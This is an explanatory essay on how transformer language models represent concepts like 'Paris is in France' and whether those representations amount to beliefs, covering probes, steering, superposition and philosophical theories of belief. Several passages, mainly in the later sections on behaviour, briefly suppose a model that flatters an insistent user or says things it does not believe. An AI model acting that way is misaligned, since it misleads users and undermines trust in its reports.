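# Concept representations in transformer parameters, and whether they amount to beliefs

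## How a transformer stores and uses concepts

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each word or piece of a word that could come next. Nearly all such models use a design called the transformer. Training sets the values of millions or billions of numbers in the network, called parameters or weights. With these numbers, a model can complete "Paris is in" with "France", name the river that runs through the city and translate the sentence into Dutch, although no line of the program states where Paris is. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, therefore look for representations, which are patterns in the network's numbers that carry information about something and that the network can use.

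Philosophers and computer scientists also dispute whether some of these patterns amount to beliefs, in the way that a person believes Paris is in France even when the subject has not come up. The dispute matters in practice because a model with something like a settled belief about Paris should answer reworded questions consistently, keep its answers under mild pushback from a user, and apply in French what it learned from English text. A model that has only separate habits of completing text need not do any of these things.

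### From tokens to a prediction

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Suppose "Paris is in" becomes three tokens, one per word. The model has a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary, and the computation starts from the embeddings of these three tokens. Each position in the text then has its own running vector, the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Every component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so the stream is the only channel between components. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states this as a formal proposition.

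Each layer of the network updates the stream in two steps, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the equations for both. The first step, attention, moves information between positions. A layer has several attention heads working in parallel. At the position of "in", a head multiplies the current vector by a learned matrix to get a query, and multiplies the vectors at "Paris", "is" and "in" by another learned matrix to get a key for each. It then scores how well each key matches the query. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Scores of 2, 0 and 1 become weights of about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The head mixes the three vectors in those proportions, multiplies the mixture by two more learned matrices and adds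 the result to the stream at "in", which now carries some information about Paris. Heads can't read from later positions, so nothing at "Paris" can depend on the words that follow it.

Then comes the MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron), which processes each position separately:

MLP(x) = g(x · W_in) · W_out

Here x is the vector in the stream, W_in and W_out are learned matrices, and g is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_in holds the pattern that one artificial neuron detects. The better x matches that pattern, the larger the neuron's value. The layer multiplies the corresponding row of W_out by this value and adds the result to the stream. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to a vector for Paris could add a vector that makes "France" a more likely output. Neurons in real models seldom have such clear roles, though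 much factual recall does seem to take place in these layers.

GPT-3 repeats this pair of steps 96 times. It then predicts the next token from a single vector, the final one at the last position. Multiplying that vector by the unembedding matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the only tokens were "France", "Germany" and "banana", with scores of 6, 3 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.002. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that everything relevant to the prediction has to reach that one vector.

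Because every component adds to the stream, researchers can also split the final score into each component's contribution. If we ignore a rescaling step called layer normalisation, a score of 6 for "France" might consist of 4 points from MLP layers, 1.5 from attention heads and 0.5 from the embedding of "in". Much of the work on locating facts starts from this kind of breakdown.

### How pretraining sets the parameters

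The matrices begin as random numbers. During pretraining, a program feeds the model passages of text, often totaling trillions of words, and compares its predictions with the tokens that actually follow. The penalty for each token, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the next token is "France" and the model gave it a probability of 0.20, the loss is 1.61. The program then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, which might raise the probability to 0.21 and reduce the loss to 1.56. It repeats this many times. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and on human ratings, so that it responds as an assistant instead of just continuing text.

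The same matrices process "Lyon is in" and "the capital of France", so an adjustment made for one sentence changes the computation for others. This gives some reason to expect shared representations rather than one entry per sentence, but does not establish them. The training objective rewards predicting the next token, whether or not the resulting statement is true. There is a Paris in Texas, and after a paragraph about Dallas, the likelier continuation of "Paris is in" may well be "Texas". Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, also warn against concluding that a model does nothing except predict tokens because prediction is what training rewarded. They call this the redescription fallacy.

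*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) provides some direct evidence of what pretraining produces in a model. It compared saved copies of Pythia-1B, a small open model, from different points in pretraining, using a crosscoder, which learns one shared list of features for the activations of several copies. Features that respond to particular tokens were replaced by more abstract ones, such as detectors for nouns formed from verbs, and this continued after accuracy had levelled off. Detectors for grammar grew stronger up to the last copy, which had seen 286 billion tokens. These findings concern grammar in one small family of models, and representations of facts about cities could develop differently.

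### Parameters and activations

The activations include the three vectors for "Paris", "is" and "in", the attention weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, and the neuron values. The model computes new activations for each input, so they differ between "Paris is in" and "Berlin is in". The parameters stay the same for both inputs, throughout a conversation and from one conversation to the next.

A small example shows the difference between parameters and activations. Suppose the parameters are W = u vᵀ, with v = (1, 0) and u = (0, 1). For an input vector x = (3, 1), the dot product of v and x is 3, so the output is 3 times u, or (0, 3). The numbers in u and v are parameters, and they define a rule for every input, which is to take the component along v and write it along u. The 3 is an activation, computed for this particular input. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026)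 describes activations as representing information and weights as reading, transforming and writing it. The paper adds that most interpretability methods study either weights or activations, but not both.

Researchers usually look for concepts in a transformer's activations rather than in its parameters. Finding "France" in the activations at the word "in" is evidence about one run of the network, but it doesn't establish that the parameters store the fact, because the information might have come from the prompt. Given "In this story Paris is in Texas. Paris is in", the activations may well carry "Texas", but that would not show that the weights store this location. To test whether the parameters store a fact, researchers usually ask without helpful context, vary the wording, and change the weights to see whether the answer changes.

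Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in the activations of Gemma 3 (an open model from Google, mainly the 27-billion-parameter version) that separated factual from non-factual answers. They then replayed conversations in which the assistant takes on an odd role, such as describing itself as a god. The readings along this direction stayed roughly the same for general science questions. Although the model's parameters had not changed, the readings flipped for questions on the topic of the conversation, so that factual answers fell on the non-factual side.

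Researchers can also take the parameters apart directly, but this work is young. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) write every weight matrix of a model as a sum of simple pieces like u vᵀ above. An optimisation procedure searches for pieces that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed for any one input. Deleting any combination of the unneeded pieces must leave the output nearly unchanged, even if the combination is chosen to do the most harm. The resulting pieces had recognisable functions, and the team could use them to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions. The model had four layers and 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

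Cao and colleagues link each piece of the weights to a feature in the activations, and have applied their method to models as large as Qwen-3-8B, which has eight billion parameters. Their main comparison covers one weight matrix in each of three models. In one test, a judge sees four texts on which one piece is active and one text on which a different piece is active, and has to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. On the matrix from Gemma-2-2B, the judge was right 62% of the time with Cao and colleagues' pieces and 20% with those found by the method of Bushnaq and colleagues. The latter is the most careful method for small models, but it found nothing recognisable in this larger one. No one yet has a readable account of all the weights in a large model, so claims about what such a model "stores" rest for now on inference from activations, edits and behaviour.

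### Directions, probes and steering

Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions, and that the vectors at "in" came out as follows.

| Input | Vector | Reading along (0.6, 0.8) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paris is in | (3, 1) | 2.6 |
| Lyon is in | (1, 3) | 3.0 |
| Berlin is in | (2, −1) | 0.4 |
| Hamburg is in | (−1, 1) | 0.2 |

Neither coordinate alone separates the French cities from the German ones, because Lyon has a lower first coordinate than Berlin, and Paris and Hamburg have the same second coordinate. The French vectors average (2, 2) and the German ones (0.5, 0). The difference is (1.5, 2), and scaling it to length 1 gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying a city's coordinates by the matching coordinates of this direction and adding the results gives the strength of "in France" in its vector. For Paris, this is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. Both French cities score higher than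 both German ones.

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models work like this in general. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) define it as the claim that an activation vector is approximately a sum of directions, one for each concept, scaled by how strongly that concept applies. Some known cases fit the hypothesis awkwardly. For example, the days of the week appear to lie on a circle in a two-dimensional plane.

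A linear probe is a direction plus a threshold. Here the rule could be "in France if the reading exceeds 1.5". Researchers fit both to labelled examples, then test them on examples not used in the fitting, such as cities left out of the table. They can use the same procedure to look for a truth direction, which separates true statements like "Paris is in France" from false ones like "Paris is in Italy".

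A probe's high accuracy on new cases shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues sort claims about a feature into six grades. The lowest is that the activations carry some information about the feature, and the highest is an account of the computation that predicts the results of new experiments. They place a successful probe near the bottom, and note that many properties of the input are linearly readable even in networks with random weights.

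Testing whether the model uses this direction requires changing its activations. Steering means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. Adding 3 times (0.6, 0.8) to the Berlin vector gives (3.8, 1.4), whose reading is 3.4, higher than that of Paris. If the model now completes "Berlin is in" with "France", later layers use something along that direction. If the answer stays "Germany", the probe had probably found something that later layers don't use. Subtracting 2.6 times the direction from the Paris vector brings its reading to zero, and one can then check whether "France" becomes less likely.

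Millière and Buckner build the same pair of tests into their account of representation. An internal state has to carry information about a feature, which probes can test, and the system has to use that information, which interventions can test. (They think genuine representation takes one thing more, a standard by which the state can be wrong, and the tests alone do not supply it.)

The direction that best predicts a concept from a model's activations may not be the one that changes its behaviour most. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, uses the example "The keys on the table". A probe predicts from the activations that the subject is plural, while a steering vector makes "are" more likely than "is". Relating the two requires an extra assumption about the geometry of the space. The two directions sometimes coincide. In several open chat models, one direction predicts whether the model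 will refuse a request, and adding or subtracting it turns refusal on or off. Levine calls steering "often brittle and unreliable", and Lampinen and colleagues found cases in which the same steering had opposite effects at different points in a conversation. The size of an intervention's effect can also differ between models. In an experiment that Shi and colleagues review, deleting one neuron that responds to French text raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

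### Superposition

A residual stream with a few thousand dimensions has room for only a few thousand directions at right angles to each other, and models seem to have use for far more concepts than that. The architecture also suggests a shortage of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues observe that one MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the stream has to carry information from 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions to just as many neurons in later layers.

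*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of features in the model Claude 3 Sonnet, defines superposition as the hypothesis that a layer with n dimensions may linearly represent many more than n features. The features' directions overlap a little, but the overlap does little harm as long as few concepts are active at once.

Levine illustrates this with five directions in a plane, arranged as a regular pentagon with 72° between neighbours. If only the first concept is active, its reading is 1. If a neighbour is active too, the reading rises to 1.31, because the cosine of 72° is 0.31, which is a tolerable error. If a concept two places away is active instead (144°, cosine −0.81), the reading drops to 0.19 and the first concept is barely detectable. Such interference is much easier to avoid in high-dimensional spaces, because the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially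 with the dimension.

Small networks built to study superposition do show it, with feature directions arranged in triangles and pentagons. The evidence is less direct for large language models, since no one has a list of their true features to check against. If they do use superposition, a probe for one concept will pick up traces of others, a steering vector will also push on neighbouring concepts, and a poor probe score will not prove that a concept is absent. Shi and colleagues give the smallest possible example, in which two rarely active concepts are stored in a single number, one as +1 and the other as −1. A decoder that treats positive and negative values separately recovers both almost perfectly, while the best linear probe never explains more than half of the variation in either.

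### Three claims in one thesis

The thesis combines three claims that can be true or false separately. One is that pretraining leaves stable representations of concepts. Here "stable" means that the same parameters produce the same usable pattern for France whether the prompt says "Paris is in", "Lyon is a city in" or something longer and more unusual. It isn't enough that the parameters stay fixed, because they do so by design. Researchers can get evidence about this claim by dissecting the weights. They can also use probes, if they test them in contexts unlike the ones they fitted them to and back up the results with interventions. The flipped readings in Gemma 3 are evidence against the claim for some concepts and contexts, and the steady readings on general science are evidence for it.

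A bolder claim is that some of these representations function as beliefs. Someone could accept that models represent France well and still deny that they believe anything about it. Testing the claim requires a standard for what counts as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, while other philosophers propose different criteria. The test also depends on the kind of belief. A standing belief, which a person holds even while thinking of something else, would correspond to something in a model's parameters, while an occurrent belief, which is active at the moment, would correspond to something in its activations. Probes for truth test for occurrent beliefs. To test for standing beliefs, researchers change the parameters so that a model answers "Paris is in Italy", either by editing the weights or by further training on documents that presuppose it,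 and then check whether the model's other answers are consistent with the change.

The remaining claim is that the way these representations are organised determines how consistent a model's answers are, how stable they are under pressure, and how far learning transfers to other languages and tasks. Behavioural tests alone cannot settle this. A model might answer twenty versions of the Paris question correctly because it uses one shared representation for all of them, or because its training text contained all twenty. A model with a good shared representation might also give way to an insistent user because later training rewarded agreement. In the most informative experiments, researchers train small models from scratch on the same facts, vary how the training text presents those facts, and compare both the models' internal organisation and their answers.

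## What would make an internal representation a belief

Philosophers usually class belief as a propositional attitude, a stance that someone takes towards a claim. One person can believe that Paris is in France while another doubts it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats these as different attitudes to the same proposition. Representing a claim is therefore not enough for believing it, since a model also has to represent "Paris is in Italy" to treat it as false.

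According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people's beliefs typically respond, more or less, to evidence, serve as fixed points in reasoning about other things, and lead people to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if the beliefs were true. A traveller who believes that Paris is in France, for example, packs a French phrasebook. Philosophers disagree about whether a believer needs a particular kind of internal state or only has to behave in the right way. No theory of belief is universally accepted, as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes, so any verdict on whether language models have beliefs depends partly on the theory behind it.

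### Three accounts of belief

Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske hold that believing something takes an internal state that represents it and plays the right causal role. Eric Schwitzgebel rejects this view but concedes in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022) that it is probably the dominant one. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein work out what it would require of a language model. Dretske requires the state to carry information, meaning that the claim has probability 1 given the state and suitable background conditions. Fodor also requires the state to cause behaviour in ways that match ordinary reasoning. Probes can test whether a state carries information and steering can test whether it has causal power, but the match with ordinary reasoning is harder to test. For example, if researchers change the model's representation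 of Paris's country from France to Italy, the model should also change its answer about which currency Parisians used before the euro.

A state that guarantees the truth of a claim can never be mistaken, so Dretske required this guarantee only at the end of a learning period, which leaves room for error afterwards. Language models learn from text that contains many falsehoods, so few of their states would provide that guarantee even at the end of learning. Some later theorists require only that the state make the claim more probable, a condition models can meet much more easily.

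Schwitzgebel, a dispositionalist, writes in a passage that Stephen Downes quotes that a person believes something when they have "the relevant pattern of behavioral, phenomenal, and cognitive dispositions". Someone who believes that Paris is in France tends to say so, to draw conclusions from it, and to feel surprised by a map that puts the city in Belgium. On this view, nothing in the mind has to correspond to the sentence "Paris is in France".

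This account is hard to apply to models because it involves the feeling of surprise, and nobody knows whether models feel anything. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) separates wide dispositionalism, which ties belief to conscious experience, from narrow dispositionalism, which does not. It argues that on every viable narrow version, language agents (systems that use a language model to plan and act) have beliefs and desires.

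Schwitzgebel also claims that dispositionalism better handles in-between cases, in which someone has some of the usual dispositions and lacks others. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, reply that Schwitzgebel's improvements to the theory do not succeed. A language model could easily be an in-between case. It might place Paris correctly in a quiz and then plan a trip that makes sense only if the city is in Texas.

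Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, the best-known interpretationists, hold that a system has beliefs if its behaviour is complex enough and attributing beliefs and desires is the best way to explain it, whatever goes on inside. Beliefs and desires have to be attributed together, because we can't use someone's belief about Paris to predict what they will do until we know what they want. Davidson adds a principle of charity, under which interpreters start by assuming that the subject is mostly right.

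This standard can seem too easy to meet, since we could describe a thermometer as believing that it is 20 degrees and wanting to display that. *AI Wellbeing* notes that some versions of pure interpretationism may have to accept this, while supplemented versions add background conditions that a thermometer might fail. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) takes up the predictive part of the idea and tests whether a model's various outputs fit a single underlying belief state. It concludes that attributing beliefs can be a useful abstraction, but grants that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that models believe anything.

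Suppose that two models answer every question about Paris identically, but one uses a single representation of the city's location and the other relies on thousands of unconnected associations. A representationalist could say that the first model has a belief and the second does not, whereas a pure interpretationist has to treat them alike.

### Do the weights hold beliefs?

Even if a model's standing beliefs would have to be in its weights, the weights might hold only the capacity to form beliefs when prompted. The same question arises for people. Hardly anyone has considered whether Paris is larger than a teacup, yet everyone would immediately say that it is. They may have believed it all along, or they may have formed the belief when asked.

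A dispositionalist can count the readiness to agree as the belief itself, and so credit a model with a standing belief if its weights reliably produce "France" and the related responses. A representationalist will want to know how the weights produce them. The weights might contain a piece like the matrix u vᵀ described earlier, which detects Paris in its input and writes "France" to its output. That piece would be a stored item and a candidate for the belief. The model might instead use its weights to compute the country each time from the city's language, river and neighbours. The weights would then hold general procedures, and any belief about Paris would exist only while the model runs.

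Giunti and Garavaglia (2026), in *The Transformer Paradigm*, describe a model's parameters in terms of procedures throughout. They use "concept" for both token vectors and the transformations that parameters perform on them. Training fixes some of these transformations, but others form only when the model reads a prompt. In attention, for instance, the keys that a model computes from the prompt themselves act as a matrix that transforms other vectors. Part of what a model does with "Paris" therefore depends on the prompt and is not fixed in the weights. This fits better with the idea that weights hold a capacity than with the idea that they hold a list of beliefs. But this use of "concept" is little help in identifying beliefs, because it covers every operation with parameters, even one that matches nothing a person would recognise.

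The philosopher Grace Helton argues that people have a belief only if they ought to give it up in the face of strong counter-evidence, and that they ought to do so only if they can. Goldstein and Levinstein apply this argument to models. A deployed model seems to fail Helton's test because its weights are fixed, but Goldstein and Levinstein answer that models do learn within a conversation. GPT-3, for example, often gives better answers about Marie Curie's nationality after seeing Einstein's and Gandhi's. On Helton's premises, models could therefore have occurrent beliefs, which respond to evidence in the prompt, but not standing ones.

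That conclusion holds only while the weights stay fixed, and developers can resume training on new documents at any time. It is less clear that the resulting changes are responses to evidence. A thousand copies of one false report might change the weights more than a single careful correction, even though a rational believer should not treat the copies as additional evidence.

### The objection from next-word prediction

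Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, argued in 2022 that a bare language model does not really know anything, because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". Herrmann and Levinstein reply that he wrongly infers how a system reaches its goal from what the goal is. Millière and Buckner call much the same mistake the redescription fallacy. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but they track the truth in some domains because doing so helps. A model might likewise track where Paris is because this helps it predict the next word of a travel guide.

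The reply defeats one argument that models lack beliefs, but it does not show that they have them. Tracking what people tend to write would also help a model predict text, and on subjects where most writers are wrong, it would help more than tracking the truth.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised a different objection in 2020, arguing that a system trained only on text "lacks the ability to connect its utterances to the world". In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable, and a highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to imitate them. It had never seen a tree, but it could use the word convincingly. Then one islander invents a catapult and describes it to the other. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus would not understand what a catapult is or be able to predict how one works.

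Goldstein and Levinstein reply that cats do affect the model, because they cause people to write about cats and that writing shapes the model's activations. This causal chain is just longer than the one through an eye. They also argue that representation doesn't always need a direct causal link. A barometer reading represents a coming storm although neither causes the other, since a drop in air pressure causes both. The octopus could also form hypotheses about what kind of world would produce such messages, much as scientists infer things too small to see, though Goldstein and Levinstein admit there is little direct evidence that models do this. They also point out that some models now take images as well as text, so the objection no longer covers all of them.

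Goldstein and Levinstein also rely on an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. Probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers edited the activations to change a square, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. The model had therefore built a representation of the board from the move lists and used it to predict moves. This is still far from showing that a model has beliefs about cities, and Goldstein and Levinstein themselves point out that the rules of Othello resemble a grammar, which permits some moves and forbids others.

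### Answering to truth

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, are willing to grant that models represent the world, but argue that this does not yet give them beliefs. Tracked snow carries information about the animals that passed, and a dictionary also carries information, but neither has beliefs. In their view, belief is distinguished by its standard of correctness. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas someone who imagines being the head chef of a French restaurant has made no mistake.

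Pretraining sets another standard, under which an internal state works properly if it helps the model match the probabilities in the training text. A simplified and false picture of the world would not be defective if it made the text easier to predict. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that models that have only been pretrained do not generally have beliefs. Models may acquire beliefs if later training rewards truthful answers, if a camera connects them to their surroundings, or if developers choose the training text for its truth. They concede that human raters can reward only answers the raters believe are true.

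This argument is hard to reconcile with the comparison to evolution. If a state's standard of correctness came only from the ultimate goal of the process that shaped it, human beliefs would be correct when they aided reproduction, not when they were true. Anyone who thinks truth became the standard for human beliefs as a means to survival needs a reason why it could not become the standard for a pretrained model's states as a means to prediction. One possible reason is that pretraining rewards the prediction of common falsehoods, though evolution can also reward useful errors.

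The view also makes belief depend on a model's history. Training on a text could produce beliefs if developers had selected the text for its truth, but not if it were true by luck. Two models with identical weights might then differ in whether they believe that Paris is in France, and no probe or conversation could reveal the difference. Researchers can more easily test a weaker version of the demand by checking whether a model's representation follows truth or popular opinion on common misconceptions.

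### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein look for conditions that are easier to test. Economists can elicit people's beliefs by offering bets or paying for good forecasts, but a model cannot collect the money and may not be motivated by it. However, researchers can read and change every activation, so the conditions apply to a candidate representation inside the model, such as a direction, together with the probe that reads it.

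**Accuracy.** The readings should be mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer, because true beliefs are supposed to explain why it performs so well. If the readings are degrees of confidence, also known as credences, researchers can score them with a rule such as the Brier score. A reading of x costs (1 − x)² if the claim is true and x² if it is false. A reading of 0.9 for "Paris is in France" costs 0.01, while the same reading for "Paris is in Italy" costs 0.81. The rule also favours honest reports. For someone whose real confidence is p, the expected cost of reporting x is

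p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x²

which is lowest when x = p.

A probe's accuracy is not enough to show that it detects truth, because researchers can check accuracy only on settled questions. True answers to those questions also tend to be easy to verify online and believed by most Westerners, so a probe that detected either of those properties could score equally well. Some early truth probes failed on sentences that contained "not", which suggests they were detecting something other than truth.

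One criterion for belief is coherence. If the probability read from a representation is 0.95 for "Paris is in France", it should be about 0.05 for "Paris is not in France". The probability for "Paris is in France and Proust was French" should not be higher than for either half, and swapping the halves should not change it. Researchers can test coherence without knowing which statements are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. Coherence is not enough to make a representation a belief, because many other things are coherent too. A representation of what is true in a novel where Paris is in Texas could pass all these tests.

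**Uniformity** requires that the same probe for truth work across subjects such as cities, arithmetic and medicine. If truth lay along one direction for cities and the opposite direction for numbers, the representation would fail this condition, because researchers would need a different decoding rule for each subject. Herrmann and Levinstein describe this as a pragmatic requirement, which better methods might make easier to meet. A model that tracked truth separately for each subject would have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of them. Uniformity is not sufficient by itself, since a direction for the past tense might also work for every subject without being a belief.

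The model has to **use** the representation in the way that a believer uses beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain, after researchers have pushed its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model then recommends the newspaper, the representation was guiding its advice. Use is hard to test this way because behaviour depends on goals as well as beliefs. A model that aims to deceive also does better with true beliefs, but it produces quite different text from an honest model. Use is also not sufficient for belief, because a model uses its representation of a plural subject to choose "are" over "is" without thereby believing anything.

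All four conditions are matters of degree, and Herrmann and Levinstein set no threshold. Human beliefs are not perfectly coherent either. The better a representation meets the conditions, the more useful it is to think of it as a belief, and a model could have one that meets them well for geography but poorly for medicine. Herrmann and Levinstein also accept that models may have no representation that meets the conditions, in which case they see little point in talking about a model's beliefs. A later experiment applied all four conditions to real models.

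### Internal evidence and behaviour

Goldstein and Levinstein also favour examining a model's internal states. They survey the main theories of mental representation and argue that language models meet the conditions of each. The Othello experiment is evidence that a model's internal states carry information and influence its behaviour. Other work shows that the relations among a model's colour concepts partly mirror the similarities people see among colours, which is what structural theories require. Some theories require a selection process to give the states their function, and Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training does this. They regard the evidence for representation as strong.

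The evidence for belief is less clear, in their view, because nearly every theory ties belief to action. Coding agents have strengthened the case for belief because they break a task into parts, write and test code, and revise their plans when something fails. It is natural to describe such an agent as believing that a certain file contains the bug. But users set the agents' goals, little carries over from one session to the next, and training may have produced competing tendencies rather than one set of desires.

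Giunti and Garavaglia worry most about instability. If a slight change of wording makes a model act very differently, it is hard to credit it with settled beliefs. Their example of how much a prompt can matter comes from a Turing test in which people had to tell GPT-4.5 from a human. Judges took the model for the human 73% of the time when a 187-word prompt gave it a personality, and 36% of the time when a 21-word prompt only told it to seem human. This shows that behaviour is sensitive to prompts, but it is weak evidence about belief, because an actor also performs better with a character to play, without changing any beliefs.

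Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two ways of dealing with instability. The first is that each conversation may create a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. This would preserve occurrent beliefs, but standing beliefs would lose much of their interest, because we could no longer predict a model's beliefs in one conversation from its beliefs in another. The second is that the model may have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say things it does not believe. This is plausible in some cases, but it could explain away any contradiction, so it is convincing only if something other than the model's answers shows what it believes.

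Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that internal methods can show that a representation is a belief. Their main example is acceptance, which the philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished from belief. To accept a claim is to treat it as good enough to act on. A traveller may plan as if the train left at 9:00 while believing that it leaves at 9:10. Acceptance guides action, can occur in any domain and has to be fairly coherent, so a representation of what a model accepts might be mistaken for a belief. Philosophers tell the two apart by changing the circumstances, because acceptance shifts with what is at stake, while belief stays the same across contexts and responds to evidence. Friedman and Duede argue that current probes are far too coarse to distinguish the two.

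Friedman and Duede want researchers to begin with behaviour and to vary the prompt, the earlier conversation, the available tools and the training. They draw a comparison with neuroscience and say that nobody would discover flight by studying a single ostrich feather. They also call for severe tests, which a system would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis were false. By that standard, twenty correct answers about Paris are poor evidence of belief. They do not reject work on a model's internals, but they deny that it can be even the largest part of the explanation.

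Lampinen and colleagues found that the readings for factual answers flipped during role play. The readings alone could not show whether the model had come to believe the new answers or had only accepted them for the sake of the story. This acceptance problem is real, but it only counts against probing in too few situations. Researchers can vary the stakes and the evidence while they read the activations, and Friedman and Duede concede this when they describe designing a suitable dataset as a research task in itself.

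Behaviour has the opposite weakness. Hofweber and colleagues propose a measure of credence that uses only a model's output probabilities. One asks "Is it the case that Paris is in France?" and adds up the probabilities of every way of agreeing, such as "yes" and "sure", and of every way of disagreeing:

credence = agree / (agree + disagree)

If agreement gets a probability of 0.72, disagreement 0.08 and evasive replies 0.20, the credence is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08), or 0.9. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that the measure fails for a model that can lie. It would also mislead us about a model that has learned to flatter. If a user insists that Paris is in Italy and the model's credence that it is in France falls to 0.3, the model may have been persuaded or merely be agreeing. Further questions can help distinguish the two, but a model that flatters consistently will flatter in those answers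 too.

Friedman and Duede can accept this because they mostly want to know whether people can trust, predict and steer models, and they largely set aside whether models have mental states. One of their examples is an experiment in which models' stated beliefs and choices of action both shifted after long reading or debate. They point out that researchers can report this result without assuming that the models believed anything. The result is therefore useful to someone deciding how to deploy a model, but it doesn't help answer whether models have beliefs.

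Goldstein and Levinstein overstate the case when they speak of "perfect internal access". Researchers have perfect access to the numbers in a model, but they understand only a small part of what the numbers do. To distinguish belief from acceptance and flattery, they would need to combine internal readings with the model's answers. They could test a model's representation of a city's location in three separate conversations. In the first, they tell the model that a traveller will miss a flight if it gets the location wrong. In the second, they show it a credible report that a border has moved. In the third, a user insists on a different location without giving evidence. A belief should change only in the second conversation. If the internal reading follows that pattern but the model's answers change to agree with the insistent user, the model is probably flattering the user. If the reading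 also changes with the stakes, acceptance is the better description.

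## Where facts sit in the weights

Since 2020, researchers have studied whether a model's weights store individual facts, such as "Paris is in France", or only general procedures for working them out. To do this, they have cut connections inside models, overwritten single facts and split weight matrices into parts that people can interpret.

### MLP layers as key-value memories

MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, which made them an obvious place to look. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading each layer as a list of pairs. The pattern a neuron detects is its key kᵢ, and the vector it adds to the stream is its value vᵢ, so the earlier formula for the layer becomes a sum over all neurons:

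MLP(x) = Σᵢ g(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

To find out what the keys detect, the team sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each key, they retrieved the 25 stretches of training text that activated it most and asked graduate students to look for patterns that recurred in at least three of them. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Keys in the lower nine layers mostly responded to surface features, such as a text ending in the word "substitutes". Those in the upper layers responded more to meaning, for example to passages about television shows.

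The values were harder to read. The team multiplied each value by the model's output matrix to see which token it promoted most, then compared that token with the word that came next in the key's strongest example. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers. In the upper layers they matched up to 3.5% of the time, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance.

These results are evidence against the idea that each neuron stores one fact. The patterns were mostly types of phrase and topic rather than specific entities such as Paris. A typical input also activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every neuron in it. A layer could therefore promote "France" through hundreds of neurons, even if "France" is not the top prediction of any of them.

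### How a model recalls a fact

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (six billion) recall facts. They used about 1,200 prompts per model, such as "Beats Music is owned by", choosing only prompts that the model completed correctly. Each prompt has a subject (Beats Music), a relation (is owned by) and an attribute that the model must supply (Apple).

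Their main method blocks attention between chosen positions. For "Paris is in", this would mean stopping the last position from attending to "Paris" in a few neighbouring layers, by setting those attention scores to minus infinity so that softmax gives them a weight of zero. If the probability of "France" then falls sharply, information was passing between the two positions at those layers. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words of the prompt cut it by 35% to 45%, and this drop came at earlier layers. So information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the subject does.

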